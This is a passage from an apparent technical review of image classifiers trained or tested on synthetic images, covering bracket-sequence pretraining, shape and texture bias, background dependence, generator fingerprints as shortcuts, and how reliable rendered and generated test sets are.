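Unlike distilled images, procedural images need not contain information from photographs of the classes in question, because a program draws them from a formula or a set of rules. *Can You Learn to See Without Images?* (Shinnick, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) lists earlier work on training networks with fractals (patterns that repeat at smaller and smaller scales), contours, waves and structured noise. Much of this work aimed to replace photographs for privacy and fairness reasons. FractalDB, a collection of fractal images, dates from 2020.

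Shinnick and colleagues trained a vision transformer on data that are not images. This kind of network normally cuts a picture into patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. They bypassed that stage and fed the network sequences of brackets, such as "( [ ] ) < >", with 64 kinds of bracket. They hid half of the closing brackets, and the network had to predict them. To do so, it has to keep track of which brackets are still open and in what order they opened.

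After this warm-up, the researchers restored the normal image input and trained the whole network on labelled photographs from ImageNet. The warm-up used 3.8 million sequences, 1% of the number of examples used in the ImageNet training.

| Preparation before training on photographs | ImageNet (%) | CIFAR-100 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (random starting values) | 77.49 | 68.52 |
| Fractal images | 78.06 | 64.61 |
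| Bracket sequences | 79.21 | 71.98 |
| Bracket sequences in shuffled order | – | 67.22 |

Warming up on the shuffled sequences, which contain the same symbols without the nesting, gave slightly lower accuracy than no warm-up. The gain therefore seems to come from learning to follow nested structure. Nearly all of the gain was in the last third of the network's layers. When a network trains on photographs, what it learns in the early layers usually transfers best, so the warm-up probably teaches something other than edges and textures.

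The comparison is not a fair test of fractals. The researchers limited fractals to the same small number of examples and discarded the part of the network that first processes the image, although FractalDB's makers had intended it to be the only pretraining data. When the researchers trained the networks on ImageNet and then on smaller datasets, starting with fractals sometimes worked best.

Shinnick and colleagues also report that the warm-up can replace 28% of the image data. They are counting the times the network processes an image during training, which fall by about 108 million from 385 million. The network processes each of ImageNet's training photographs about 300 times, so the 28% does not mean that a developer could collect 28% fewer photographs.

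A network trained only on brackets cannot label a picture of a dog. It learns about the classes only in the later training on photographs. The 1.7-point gain on ImageNet shows that a network can learn some abilities useful for classification without any images, but it does not show that abstract data can replace pictures of the objects.

### Whether the hidden features belong to the objects

The experiments with altered and masked photographs seem to be further evidence that a classifier's accuracy does not show what it relies on. The networks that Carter and colleagues trained from different random starts had almost the same accuracy, yet the pixels that were enough for one network to classify an image were seldom enough for another. An outsider also could not tell from the 43.7% accuracy of the classifier trained with fixed targets that its training labels all looked wrong.

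A more favourable reading is that the features are real regularities in images of the objects that people miss. Ilyas and colleagues observe that a tail or ears are no more natural to a classifier than any other equally predictive pattern. The faint patterns they studied also helped predict the labels of new photographs, and did so for several network designs, so the patterns are not accidents of one training set.

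Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, tested whether such patterns are small parts of visible features, such as a cat's whiskers, or separate traces of how the dataset was made. They trained networks on altered photographs with fixed targets, as in the earlier experiment, then tested the networks on images rebuilt so that only the features of a robust network indicated the class. If the faint patterns were unrelated to robust features, the networks should have scored below chance, because the robust features had indicated the wrong labels in training.

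They scored 11.1% to 14.3% on CIFAR-10, where chance is 10%. On the nine groups of ImageNet animals, they scored 21.8% to 24.4%, where Springer and colleagues put chance at about 11%. This supports the idea that some non-robust features are tied to visible parts of objects. But the CIFAR-10 effect is small, and the same network labelled only 21.9% of ordinary test photographs correctly, half the figure that Ilyas and colleagues reported. It is unclear how much of a normal classifier's accuracy comes from such parts.

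The two readings are compatible, since a regularity can be real even if the score doesn't reveal it. It is still unclear whether a given pattern comes from the object or from the way people collected, resized and compressed the pictures. Testing on CIFAR-10.1 cannot settle this because its makers designed it to resemble CIFAR-10. A more informative test of the classifiers trained on altered images would use photographs from quite different cameras and sources.

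A pattern that belongs to the object may still be a poor basis for recognising it. In Ilyas and colleagues' experiments, the ordinary network labelled 95.3% of CIFAR-10's test photographs correctly, but its accuracy fell to zero when an adversary could change the pixels by the same small amount used to build the altered training sets. A network trained to resist such changes scored 90.8% on the unaltered photographs and 70.9% on the altered ones.

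## Which visual cues classifiers trained on synthetic images rely on

To find out which features a classifier uses, researchers make or collect images in which an object's shape conflicts with its texture, its background belongs to something else, or its setting is unusual. They have used all three kinds of images to test classifiers trained on synthetic images.

### Conflicting shapes and textures

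The best-known test comes from Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. (CNNs are convolutional neural networks, such as ResNet-50.) They used style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another, to combine 160 photographs of objects with 48 photographs of textures such as animal skin. The resulting 1,280 images cover 16 everyday categories. They include the cat with elephant skin that Firestone discusses. A classifier may answer with the category of the shape, the category of the texture, or something else. Shape bias ignores the last group:

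shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers).

Suppose a classifier gives 240 shape answers, 720 texture answers and 320 others. Its shape bias is 240/960, or 25%.

People had a shape bias of 95.9%, while four networks trained on ImageNet ranged from 17.2% to 42.9%, with ResNet-50 at 22.1%. Geirhos and colleagues then repainted every ImageNet training photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that surface texture no longer predicted the class. A ResNet-50 trained only on these repainted pictures had a shape bias of 81%. It was less accurate than the ordinary ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs (60.2% against 76.1%) but more accurate under every distortion they tried except blur. Many researchers took this to mean that shape bias makes a network robust.

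### Swapped backgrounds and unusual settings

*Noise or Signal* (2020) measures dependence on the background with ImageNet-9, which groups ImageNet pictures into nine broad classes. The researchers cut out each object and pasted it onto the background of another picture. In the Mixed-Same set, the new background comes from a picture of the same class, and in Mixed-Rand it comes from a random class. Then

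background gap = accuracy on Mixed-Same − accuracy on Mixed-Rand.

Mixed-Same is the control because cutting and pasting leaves marks that can themselves lower accuracy. In *Is Synthetic Data all We Need?*, Singh, Navaratnam and colleagues (2024) tested a ResNet-50 trained on photographs. It labelled 95.43% of the original pictures correctly, 87.04% of Mixed-Same and 81.36% of Mixed-Rand. The misleading background accounted for only 5.68 points of the drop of about 14, which is the difference between Mixed-Same and Mixed-Rand.

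The *FOCUS* (2021) dataset contains about 21,000 images made without cutting and pasting. Each is labelled with the object's location, the weather and the time of day, and some of the combinations are uncommon, such as an airplane in a forest. Singh and colleagues calculate a context score by dividing a classifier's accuracy on images with k uncommon attributes by its accuracy on images with none. If accuracy falls from 80% to 40%, the score is 50%. A low score doesn't prove that the classifier relied on the setting, since an object in fog or at night may also be harder to see.

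Both tests treat a background as either right or wrong. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) instead measures how distant the background is in meaning from the object, and reports that recognition declines steadily as that distance grows. As a control, the study puts cut-out objects on plain black, white or noise backgrounds to measure how well a model recognises the object alone.

### Generated images compared with photographs

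Singh and colleagues compared four models trained on generated images with nine trained on real ones. Two of the four were supervised, meaning they learned from class labels. Sariyildiz and colleagues trained one, a ResNet-50, on their ImageNet clone, and Fan and colleagues trained the other, a ViT-B vision transformer, on 16 million images. The third, SynCLR, is self-supervised and learned its features from 600 million images without class labels. The fourth, SynCLIP, learned to match 371 million images with their captions.

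The table pairs these models with the most similar ones trained on real images. MoCo v3 is a self-supervised method that the researchers used with ImageNet photographs. The context column covers pictures with two uncommon attributes. The last two columns give the share of its ordinary accuracy that each model kept, first on photographs with ten kinds of common damage, such as noise, blur and compression, and then under small adversarial changes.

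| Model | Training images | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Background gap (points) | Context score (%) | Kept under damage (%) | Kept under adversarial changes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Real | 80.1 | 5.7 | 38.7 | 66.1 | 33.6 |
| ResNet-50 | Synthetic | 42.9 | 8.5 | 44.5 | 33.5 | 5.0 |
| ViT-B | Real | 76.8 | 7.9 | 49.7 | 69.7 | 35.7 |
| ViT-B | Synthetic | 51.0 | 5.4 | 50.3 | 49.8 | 17.4 |
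| DINOv2 | Real | 84.5 | 6.0 | 54.5 | 83.9 | 22.6 |
| MoCo v3 | Real | 76.7 | 9.5 | 45.0 | 70.8 | 17.2 |
| SynCLR | Synthetic | 80.5 | 6.2 | 58.4 | 62.0 | 9.1 |
| CLIP | Real | 68.3 | 5.9 | 63.1 | 66.8 | 12.8 |
| SynCLIP | Synthetic | 55.1 | 5.3 | 54.4 | 42.6 | 4.4 |

SynCLIP had the highest shape bias of all 13 models. The synthetic ViT-B had a higher shape bias than every other supervised or self-supervised model, and SynCLR was about level with MoCo v3. Singh and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. Generated images may vary a lot in shape, and they may also lack variety in texture, which would push a network towards shape by default. The second reason fits the evidence that recent generators reproduce an object's layout better than its surface.

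Training on synthetic images did little harm to how models handled backgrounds and settings. The paper concludes that supervised models trained on photographs beat the synthetic ViT-B on everything except shape bias, but in its own figures the two ViT-B models are level on context and the synthetic one has the smaller background gap. The synthetic ResNet-50 did worse than its 8.5-point gap suggests, because it labelled only 44.4% of Mixed-Same correctly. It therefore lost about a fifth of its correct answers, compared with about a fifteenth for the ResNet-50 trained on photographs.

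All four had much more trouble with damaged photographs. Singh and colleagues attribute this to the training images, since real collections contain noisy, blurred and compressed pictures and generated ones mostly do not. For SynCLR, the type of damage mattered. It did worse than MoCo v3 on all five of the simpler kinds, by almost 14 points for noise, but slightly better on four of the five kinds that take depth into account, such as fog and near focus.

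Adversarial changes also hurt the models trained on synthetic images most within each group. The one exception was MAE, a self-supervised model trained on photographs, which kept only 1% of its accuracy. The training method can therefore matter as much as the source of the images.

Singh and colleagues also tested calibration, which is how well a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. They sorted predictions into 20 bins by confidence and computed

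expected calibration error = Σ (share of predictions in the bin) × |accuracy in the bin − average confidence in the bin|.

A bin of predictions made with 90% confidence, of which 70% are correct, adds 0.2 times its share of all predictions to the calibration error. The paper describes the synthetic models as mostly well calibrated on ImageNet, less so on the renditions in ImageNet-R, and poorly on the difficult photographs in ImageNet-A. That description seems too favourable to the supervised models, because a separate comparison in the paper gives the synthetic ViT-B an error of 0.28. SynCLIP's error was 0.16, close to the 0.14 of a CLIP model trained on the same number of real images.

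The supervised models were also poor at giving lower confidence to pictures from outside ImageNet. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the ViT-B trained on synthetic images averaged 0.74 and the one trained on real images averaged 0.84. SynCLR scored 0.88, between MoCo v3 and DINOv2.

SynCLR learned from almost 40 times as many images as the synthetic ViT-B, and its final layer was again trained on labelled ImageNet photographs, so its results don't show that self-supervised training makes synthetic images safe to train on.

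### Generators adapted to reduce bias

Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Low-Biased General Annotated Dataset Generation*, tried to make training images that encourage classifiers to use better cues. Their method, lbGen, adapts Stable Diffusion 1.5 using only the names of ImageNet's classes. The idea is that a class name, unlike a collection of photographs, does not come with a typical background. lbGen uses CLIP to compare each generated image with a short description, such as "photo of" plus the class name, and adjusts the generator to bring the two closer. A second objective makes the images as a whole resemble the full set of class names in CLIP's features, and a third rewards image quality.

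They trained the same networks with the same settings on each dataset, so this is a cleaner comparison than that of Singh and colleagues. The table gives the results for ResNet-50. RealFake is an earlier synthetic dataset designed to match ImageNet's distribution. A lower texture score means the network followed texture less often on the conflicting images. The context score is an average over one to three uncommon attributes.

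| Training images | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Texture score (%) | Context score (%) | Background gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 76.2 | 60.9 | 60.0 | 6.8 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, unadapted | 45.8 | 60.7 | 55.3 | 8.0 |
| RealFake | 69.8 | 69.2 | 60.1 | 8.2 |
| lbGen | 46.1 | 56.1 | 64.7 | 6.4 |

The network trained on lbGen's images did best on every cue test, but its ImageNet accuracy was 30 points lower than that of the network trained on photographs. Some of that gap may exist because it did not learn patterns peculiar to ImageNet. When Jiang and colleagues used the networks as feature extractors and fitted a simple classifier to photographs from eight other datasets, lbGen's features gave higher accuracy than ImageNet's on six of them. Still, the lbGen network mislabels more than half of ImageNet's photographs, so it has not learned the classes well, whichever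 cues it relies on.

The table is also evidence against a general claim that synthetic images increase shape bias. Images from unadapted Stable Diffusion left ResNet-50's texture score almost unchanged, and RealFake's images raised it by 8 points.

### Generator traces as shortcuts

Most generators also leave a faint, regular pattern in their images. If the pattern appears in one class but not another, a classifier can use it to tell the classes apart.

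Wimmer, Söllinger and Uhl (2024) encountered this problem with product security labels in *The Risk of Image Generator-Specific Traces in Synthetic Training Data*. Peeling off a label exposes a grid-like "VOID" pattern, and a classifier has to decide from a phone scan whether the label is authentic or void. They had about 240,000 real training scans of authentic labels and 20,000 of void ones. They made synthetic scans with a GAN and with a diffusion model, training a separate generator for each class, and tested every classifier on real scans.

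| Authentic training scans | Void training scans | Authentic labels correct (%) | Void labels correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | Real | 99 | 84 |
| GAN | Real | 12 | 98 |
| Diffusion | Real | 42 | 96 |
| GAN | GAN | 99 | 69 |
| Diffusion | Diffusion | 88 | 73 |

Replacing only the authentic scans with synthetic ones hurt performance far more than replacing both classes, even though it left more real scans in the training set, so poor image quality cannot explain the difference. In the mixed sets, every image in the authentic class was synthetic and every image in the void class was real, so a network could separate the classes by detecting the generator, without using the VOID pattern. All the test scans were real, like the void scans in training, so the network classified most of them as void. With full-size GAN images, it classified every authentic label as void.

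To make the traces visible, Wimmer and colleagues computed the Fourier transform F of each image, which shows how strongly each frequency of repeating pattern is present, and compared averages over 5,000 synthetic and 5,000 real scans:

fingerprint = average of log|F(synthetic)| − average of log|F(real)|.

The GAN images produced a clear grid, whereas images with no trace of a generator would have given a result close to zero everywhere. Each generator had a different fingerprint for each class. Networks trained entirely on synthetic scans could therefore also have learned to tell the classes apart by their generators' fingerprints, which may partly explain why they did worse than the network trained on real scans. The experiment does not separate this effect from the effect of ordinary flaws in the images.

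Two methods for hiding traces from deepfake detectors hardly changed the fingerprints and did not solve the problem. When they were applied to the GAN images in the mixed training set, one raised accuracy on authentic labels from 12% to 20%, and the other lowered it to 3%.

The same shortcut appears in class-incremental learning, in which a classifier learns new classes in stages and must not forget the old ones. A developer who cannot keep the old photographs, perhaps for privacy reasons, may replace them with generated images, so that the training images are all synthetic for old classes and all real for new ones. *Breaking the Synthetic-Real Domain Shortcut* (2026) tested this on CIFAR-100, split into ten stages, with images from the recent generator Qwen-Image. Accuracy averaged only 33.27% over the stages. The network still distinguished well between classes from the same stage, but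 it assigned most photographs of old classes to the newest classes.

A simplified model shows how this happens. Let y be +1 for a new class and −1 for an old one. Let the vector s stand for the features that separate the classes and d for those that separate real images from synthetic ones, with s and d at right angles. In training, the two always change together, so an image's features are

z = y(s + d).

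Training therefore produces a classifier whose weights point along s + d, and it answers "new" when the score (s + d)·z is positive. A photograph of an old class has the features of an old class but those of a real image, so z = d − s. Its score is

(s + d)·(d − s) = |d|² − |s|².

If d has length 2 and s has length 1, the score is 4 − 1 = 3, and the classifier wrongly labels the image "new". A synthetic image of that old class scores −5 and is labelled correctly, so a test set with the same mixture as the training set would not reveal the shortcut.

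The paper's remedy, DREAM, also generates images of the new classes and compares them with the available photographs to find the directions in which real and synthetic features differ. It then centres the real and synthetic features on the same point, shrinks them along those directions, and pulls synthetic features towards real ones of the same class. This raised accuracy to 69.73%. Shrinking the features by 80% worked best. Removing those directions completely lowered accuracy to 56.92%, apparently because they also carry information about the classes.

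Without DREAM, accuracy averaged 39.21% when images for half the old classes came from Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the rest from Qwen-Image, slightly better than the 32.96% with a single generator. The shortcut remained, because only the new classes had real images. Where photographs of every class exist, a simpler precaution is to give each class the same proportions of real images and of images from each generator, so that an image's source does not help predict its label.

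### From more shape bias to better recognition

Some classifiers trained on synthetic images rely heavily on shape, but a high shape bias does not necessarily make a classifier robust. Golpayegani, St-Amant and Bouguila (2024), in *Clarifying Myths About the Relationship Between Shape Bias, Accuracy, and Robustness*, tested this by training a ResNet-50 on photographs from 100 ImageNet classes plus altered copies, using each of 39 kinds of alteration in turn. They then measured accuracy on 17 shifted test sets. As shape bias rose, accuracy usually rose on the five sets with a changed style, such as sketches and silhouettes, but fell on the 12 with noise, blur and similar damage.

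Even on style, some of the gain is to be expected, because the images used to measure shape bias are one of the five style sets. The alterations that helped most overall had little to do with texture. Darkening the pictures helped most, followed by stretching and squeezing parts of them, which raised average accuracy on the shifted sets from 38.9% to 43.0% and accuracy on ordinary photographs from 89.1% to 94.9%.

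The synthetic models are further counterexamples. SynCLIP had the highest shape bias in the study by Singh and colleagues but kept much less of its accuracy on damaged photographs than CLIP did. Mixing real and synthetic images in CLIP's training set raised its shape bias from 52% to 60% without changing its accuracy or the share it kept under damage. Singh and colleagues also varied the prompts for the synthetic ViT-B, with 16 million images each time:

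| Prompt | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Shape bias (%) | Context score (%) | Kept under damage (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class name | 51 | 56 | 50 | 42 |
| Class name in standard phrases | 55 | 69 | 50 | 54 |
| Class name with a caption | 60 | 45 | 59 | 44 |

Of the three training sets, the one made with captions gave the highest accuracy and the best results in uncommon settings, despite giving the lowest shape bias. The one made with standard phrases gave the highest shape bias and the best results on damaged photographs.

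The shape-bias score is also an unreliable measure of how well a network uses shape. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, point out that a model with 8% shape answers and 2% texture answers gets the same score, 80%, as one with 80% shape answers and 20% texture answers. When they let ImageNet-trained CNNs choose from all their labels, 4% of the answers on images whose shape and texture conflicted matched the shape and 21% matched the texture, so the usual score leaves out about three-quarters of the answers. They made separate images for each cue and measured how high each network ranked the correct label. Among 32 versions of ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet in different ways, those that did better with both shape and texture were more accurate on ordinary photographs.

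Researchers disagree about whether ordinary networks depend mainly on texture. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, removed one cue at a time instead of setting two against each other. A ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when they smoothed away texture, but only 28% when they cut each picture into a six-by-six grid and shuffled the pieces, which destroys the shapes of an object's parts. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, object that shuffling may destroy more information than smoothing does. They estimated how much each alteration reduced the differences between classes, and compared blur with warping at levels where that reduction was equal. All five CNNs they tested lost more accuracy from blur, which suggests that they rely more on texture.

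### Which cues are the right ones

If a classifier's answers change when a cue test changes a particular cue, that is direct evidence that the classifier uses that cue. Calling this dependence a fault requires a further judgement about which cues should matter, and that judgement is already part of each test's design. The shape-bias test counts a cat with elephant skin as a cat because people do, and the background test is based on the assumption that a classifier should ignore a lawn.

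Those assumptions are reasonable for household objects and animals, but not for every kind of image. Burgert and colleagues found that classifiers for medical images depended most on colour, and that those for satellite and aerial images depended more on texture than ordinary photo classifiers did. Making either kind rely on shape could stop it from using the colour or texture that identifies diseased tissue or a crop. Background can also be legitimate evidence if the classifier will only be used where the same objects and backgrounds occur together.

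The tests also cover only the cues someone thought to vary. A developer could have measured how much the security-label classifier relied on shape, background and context without learning that it was detecting the generator. The problem showed up immediately on real scans of authentic labels.

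## Accuracy measured on synthetic test images

Researchers make the images for many cue tests because suitable photographs are hard to find. Developers can use synthetic test images to estimate a classifier's accuracy on photographs without collecting new ones, or to see which changes cause errors by varying one property of a scene at a time, such as pose or lighting. The estimate is right only if the synthetic images are, on average, as hard for the classifier as photographs. A test of one property works only if changing it lowers accuracy on synthetic images about as much as it would on photographs.

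### Predicting accuracy from a generator's samples

Zhang, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *On Predicting Generalization using GANs*, tried a very simple estimate. They took classifiers trained on photographs, trained a GAN on the same photographs, and had it generate a labelled test set. A classifier's accuracy on the generated images was their prediction of its accuracy on held-out photographs, with no further adjustment. To measure how well the predictions fit, they used

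R² = 1 − Σ(real accuracy − prediction)² / Σ(real accuracy − average real accuracy)².

An R² of 1 means every prediction is exact, and an R² of 0 means the predictions are no better than predicting the average for every classifier. For several families of network, R² was 0.804 on CIFAR-10 and 0.918 on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. For a public collection of 756 trained networks, it ranged from 0.928 to 0.995.

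This is surprising, because images from GANs are poor training data. But a test set needs less variety than a training set. A thousand random photographs would be enough to estimate a classifier's accuracy fairly, but far too few to train it well. Zhang and colleagues also found that, in well-trained classifiers, the internal features for the generated images were closer to those for the test photographs than to those for the training photographs, even though the GAN had learned only from the training photographs. They know of no theory that fully explains why the method works.

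The test photographs came from the same collections as the training photographs, so the results don't show that a GAN can predict accuracy on photographs from a different source, such as ObjectNet. Researchers could measure accuracy on the same collection by setting aside some of the original photographs for testing. The GAN method is most attractive when there are too few photographs to do this, but Zhang and colleagues left out two small datasets, of flowers and pets, because standard GAN training did not suit them.

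The method also assumes that the classifier learned from photographs. If it learned from the generator's own images, the same calculation gives only its ordinary accuracy on synthetic images. One such classifier in *When Pretty Isn't Useful* labelled 97.9% of synthetic images correctly but only 9.9% of photographs. The correlation among the 90 networks of Odunlami and colleagues suggests that such scores can still help to rank network designs.

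### Classifiers tested on CIFAR-10 and GenSyn10

*GenSyn10* (July 2026) allows a rough check of the idea with much newer generators, though these weren't trained specifically on CIFAR-10. It reports the accuracy of 17 classifiers on CIFAR-10 photographs and on generated images of the same ten classes, before and after further training on generated images. The table shows five of the classifiers.

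| Classifier | Photographs, before (%) | Generated, before (%) | Photographs, after (%) | Generated, after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-Base | 98.8 | 96.9 | 94.5 | 99.8 |
| ConvNeXtV2-Base | 98.3 | 96.4 | 73.6 | 99.8 |
| ViT-Base/16 | 95.0 | 92.8 | 95.1 | 99.9 |
| MobileNetV2 | 94.1 | 85.0 | 73.4 | 98.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 93.7 | 84.7 | 52.0 | 98.7 |

Before the further training, every classifier did worse on the generated images than on the real ones, by 5.1 points on average. Across the 17 classifiers, the two accuracies had a correlation of about 0.93. But using accuracy on the generated images directly as a prediction of accuracy on the real ones, as Zhang and colleagues did, gives an R² of about −1.3, so guessing the average real-image accuracy for every classifier would have been more accurate.

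The size of the error depended on how the classifier had been trained. The seven classifiers with weights trained for CIFAR-10 lost 7 to 9 points of accuracy on the generated images, while nine of the ten pretrained on ImageNet lost less than 4.5. As a result, the accuracies of ViT-Base/16 and MobileNetV2 differed by 0.9 points on photographs but by 7.8 points on generated images.

After the further training, 16 of the 17 classifiers scored above 98.5% on generated images, but their accuracy on photographs ranged from 52.0% to 95.1%. Scores on the generated test set no longer showed whether a classifier had kept its ability to label photographs or lost nearly half of it.

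### Rendered tests of pose, background and light

A renderer gives exact control over a scene. In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) rendered 3D models of 30 objects from ImageNet classes, mostly vehicles, against a plain background. The classifier Inception-v3 labelled 83.23% of the standard views correctly, slightly above its 77.45% on ImageNet. When the researchers chose positions and rotations at random, its median accuracy across the objects was 3.09%. Tilting an object about 8 degrees from a correctly labelled pose was often enough to cause an error.

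The test made every rotation equally likely, but school buses on the road are rarely upside down, so the 3.09% does not estimate how often the classifier would be wrong in traffic. It does show that success on ordinary views is little evidence of success on most other views.

To check the renderings, Alcorn and colleagues collected 150 web photographs that Inception-v3 had mislabelled and rendered matching objects in the same poses. When the photographed pose looked unusual, the classifier also mislabelled 98.3% of the renderings. When the pose looked ordinary, the classifier labelled about 45% of the renderings correctly, so those renderings were easier to classify than the photographs. The 98.3% is weaker evidence than it looks, since the classifier typically failed on about 97% of random poses. The check also started from failures on photographs, so it cannot show how many failures on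 renderings would recur on photographs. The researchers also filmed four real objects, including an umbrella and a mobile phone, and found similar errors at strange angles.

In *3DB*, Leclerc, Salman and colleagues (2021) tested whether a classifier's results on renderings carry over to physical objects. They built a 3D copy of a real studio and rendered objects in it. For each object, they picked five renderings that a ResNet-18 had labelled correctly and five that it had labelled incorrectly, then recreated all ten scenes in the studio and photographed them. The classifier was right on both versions or wrong on both in 85% of cases, compared with about half if the results were unrelated. Agreement was lower for metallic objects such as a hammer and a drill.

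This is good evidence that rendered tests can find real failures, but 85% agreement can still hide a large error in the overall score. Suppose the 85% applied equally to successes and failures, and a classifier labelled 95% of renderings correctly. Its expected accuracy on matching photographs would be

0.95 × 0.85 + 0.05 × 0.15 = 81.5%.

One 3D model is also a poor sample of a whole class. In easy poses on a white background, the ResNet-18 correctly classified 100% of the baseball renderings, compared with 66% of ImageNet's baseball photographs. For bowls, it was right on 17.5% of the renderings and 84% of the photographs. Comparing renderings of the same object is safer. When Leclerc and colleagues changed only the liquid in a coffee mug, the classifier gave the same answer for just 20.7% of the viewpoints. It was most likely to answer "coffee mug" when the mug contained coffee.

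*PUG* (2023), from researchers at Meta and in Montréal, applies this approach on a larger scale. Its ImageNet test set has 88,328 images rendered with a game engine, showing 724 objects in 151 classes. The images vary one factor at a time. The table gives average accuracy for four of the 11 models tested.

| Model | ImageNet (%) | Size varied (%) | Texture varied (%) | Light varied (%) | Background varied (%) |
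|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 81.5 | 35.7 | 27.0 | 13.6 | 29.5 |
| ViT-Large | 85.8 | 46.4 | 42.9 | 8.9 | 34.6 |
| Swin | 83.6 | 52.9 | 40.1 | 19.1 | 42.0 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 72.8 | 50.6 | 41.1 | 4.3 | 33.0 |

The paper found no statistically significant relation between these scores and ImageNet accuracy, and takes this as a sign that the test measures something ImageNet misses. That may be true, but models mostly kept their ranking when retested on new photographs, so the rendering itself might also have changed the ranking here. Accuracy was low whichever factor varied, which suggests that part of the loss comes from something all the renderings share. The low scores under varied light are especially hard to interpret without knowing how well people recognise the objects in the darkest scenes.

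### ImageNet-D and the selection of hard images

A text-to-image generator can put an object in settings that would be laborious to build in 3D. In *ImageNet-D*, Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2024) used Stable Diffusion to combine 113 object classes with 468 backgrounds, 47 textures and 32 materials, producing pictures such as a bench in a swimming pool. A large CLIP model labelled about 94% to 96% of these images correctly, compared with 74.6% on ImageNet and 66.9% on ObjectNet, so the unusual combinations seem to have been easy for it.

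The researchers then kept only images that four models had all mislabelled, and had people remove pictures that were unclear or did not show the intended object. On the remaining 4,835 images, a ResNet-101 scored 12.6%, down from 67.7% on ImageNet, and a smaller CLIP model scored 21.9%, down from 68.0%.

The researchers selected the images for being hard, so these drops do not measure the effect of strange backgrounds. As a control, they selected ImageNet photographs in the same way, and the smaller CLIP model scored 11.1% on them, lower than on the generated images. The multimodal model LLaVA scored 41.4% on those photographs and 49.7% on ImageNet-D. It had two answers to choose from, so 49.7% is no better than guessing.

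Another experiment suggests that many of the failures are specific to generated images. Further training on ImageNet and easy generated images raised a ResNet-18's accuracy on ImageNet-D from 8.6% to 27.9%, but raised its accuracy on ObjectNet's photographs only from 21.5% to 26.1%. Further training on ImageNet alone raised ObjectNet accuracy to 24.8%. Most of what the network learned about ImageNet-D therefore did not help it recognise real objects in unusual settings.

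### When 8% of the images show the wrong object

A generator can introduce label errors into a test set as well as a training set. When researchers built GenSyn10, one generator sometimes drew bulls instead of bullfrogs, so they added scientific names to the prompts and generated those pictures again. In *Leaving Reality to Imagination* (Bansal and Grover, 2023), 20 people looked for the intended class in 40 images. They found it 96% of the time in ImageNet photographs and 86% in Stable Diffusion images made from class names. These figures are rough because only ten images came from each source.

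Suppose that 8% of a synthetic test set shows the wrong object. Let a be the classifier's accuracy on the correctly drawn images and b the share of wrongly drawn images on which its answer matches the prompt. Then

score = 0.92a + 0.08b.

If 8% of the test labels are wrong, a classifier that correctly names the object in every image scores 92%. A higher score requires matching some of the wrong labels. If a classifier scores 85% and we don't know how often it matches the wrong labels, its accuracy on the correctly labelled images could be anywhere from 83.7% to 92.4%. Generating more images does not narrow this range.

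The errors can also reverse a comparison between classifiers. In this example, classifier B has learned some of the generator's mistakes, perhaps by training on the generator's images.

| Classifier | Accuracy on correctly drawn images, a (%) | Agreement with wrong labels, b (%) | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 0 | 82.8 |
| B | 88 | 75 | 87.0 |

A test of one property, such as background, can mislead in a similar way, because generators may draw the wrong object more often in unusual scenes. If 2% of images with ordinary backgrounds and 8% of those with strange backgrounds show the wrong object, classifier A's score falls from 88.2% to 82.8%. The strange backgrounds seem to cause this 5.4-point drop, but the classifier's accuracy on correctly drawn images is 90% with both kinds of background.

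### Easy images, shared training and generator traces

Synthetic test images can be easier to classify than photographs even when their labels are correct. GenSyn10's prompts specify a single main subject in sharp focus, and only a fifth of them add difficulties such as partial occlusion or motion blur. By one common measure, its images cover about 26% of the variety in CIFAR-10. Bansal and Grover's prompts included tattoos, sculptures and embroidery, which made the images harder than photographs for classifiers trained on photographs. The table compares accuracy on ImageNet's validation photographs with accuracy on 50,000 images that Stable Diffusion made from these prompts.

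| Classifier | Photographs (%) | Generated images (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNeXt-101, trained on photographs | 79.3 | 55.9 |
| ResNeXt-101, trained on photographs and generated images | 80.4 | 89.0 |
| MaxViT, trained on photographs | 88.3 | 68.6 |
| CLIP, zero-shot | 68.3 | 71.9 |

Adding generated images to the training set raised ResNeXt-101's accuracy by 33 points on generated images but by only about 1 point on photographs. CLIP's accuracy was 20 points below MaxViT's on photographs but 3 points above it on generated images. Bansal and Grover point out that Stable Diffusion uses part of CLIP to encode its prompts, so the two models may represent a class's appearance similarly. A synthetic test can therefore favour a classifier that shares a component or training images with the generator.

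Filtering with CLIP is a common way to remove incorrectly drawn images, but it has the same weakness and also removes difficult images. When Bansal and Grover discarded images that CLIP matched poorly to their class names, the first ResNeXt-101's accuracy rose from 55.9% to 73.2% on generated images, but also from 79.3% to 90.8% on photographs. Having people judge the images without seeing the prompts is a better check.

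A generator may also leave traces that confuse some classifiers more than others. Zhang and colleagues saw something like this when they trained a GAN on randomly cropped and flipped photographs. Its images still predicted accuracy well for classifiers trained with the same alterations, but clearly less well for those trained without them.

Image generators can leave detectable traces even in very small images. Networks trained to separate GenSyn10's 32-by-32-pixel images from CIFAR-10 photographs were right at least 97% of the time. When the generated test images came from a generator not used in training, accuracy fell to between 79% and 96%, so the traces differ partly from one generator to another. Repeating a test with images from a second generator can show whether a result depends on the first, but it won't reveal a bias that both share.

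### Validation against photographs

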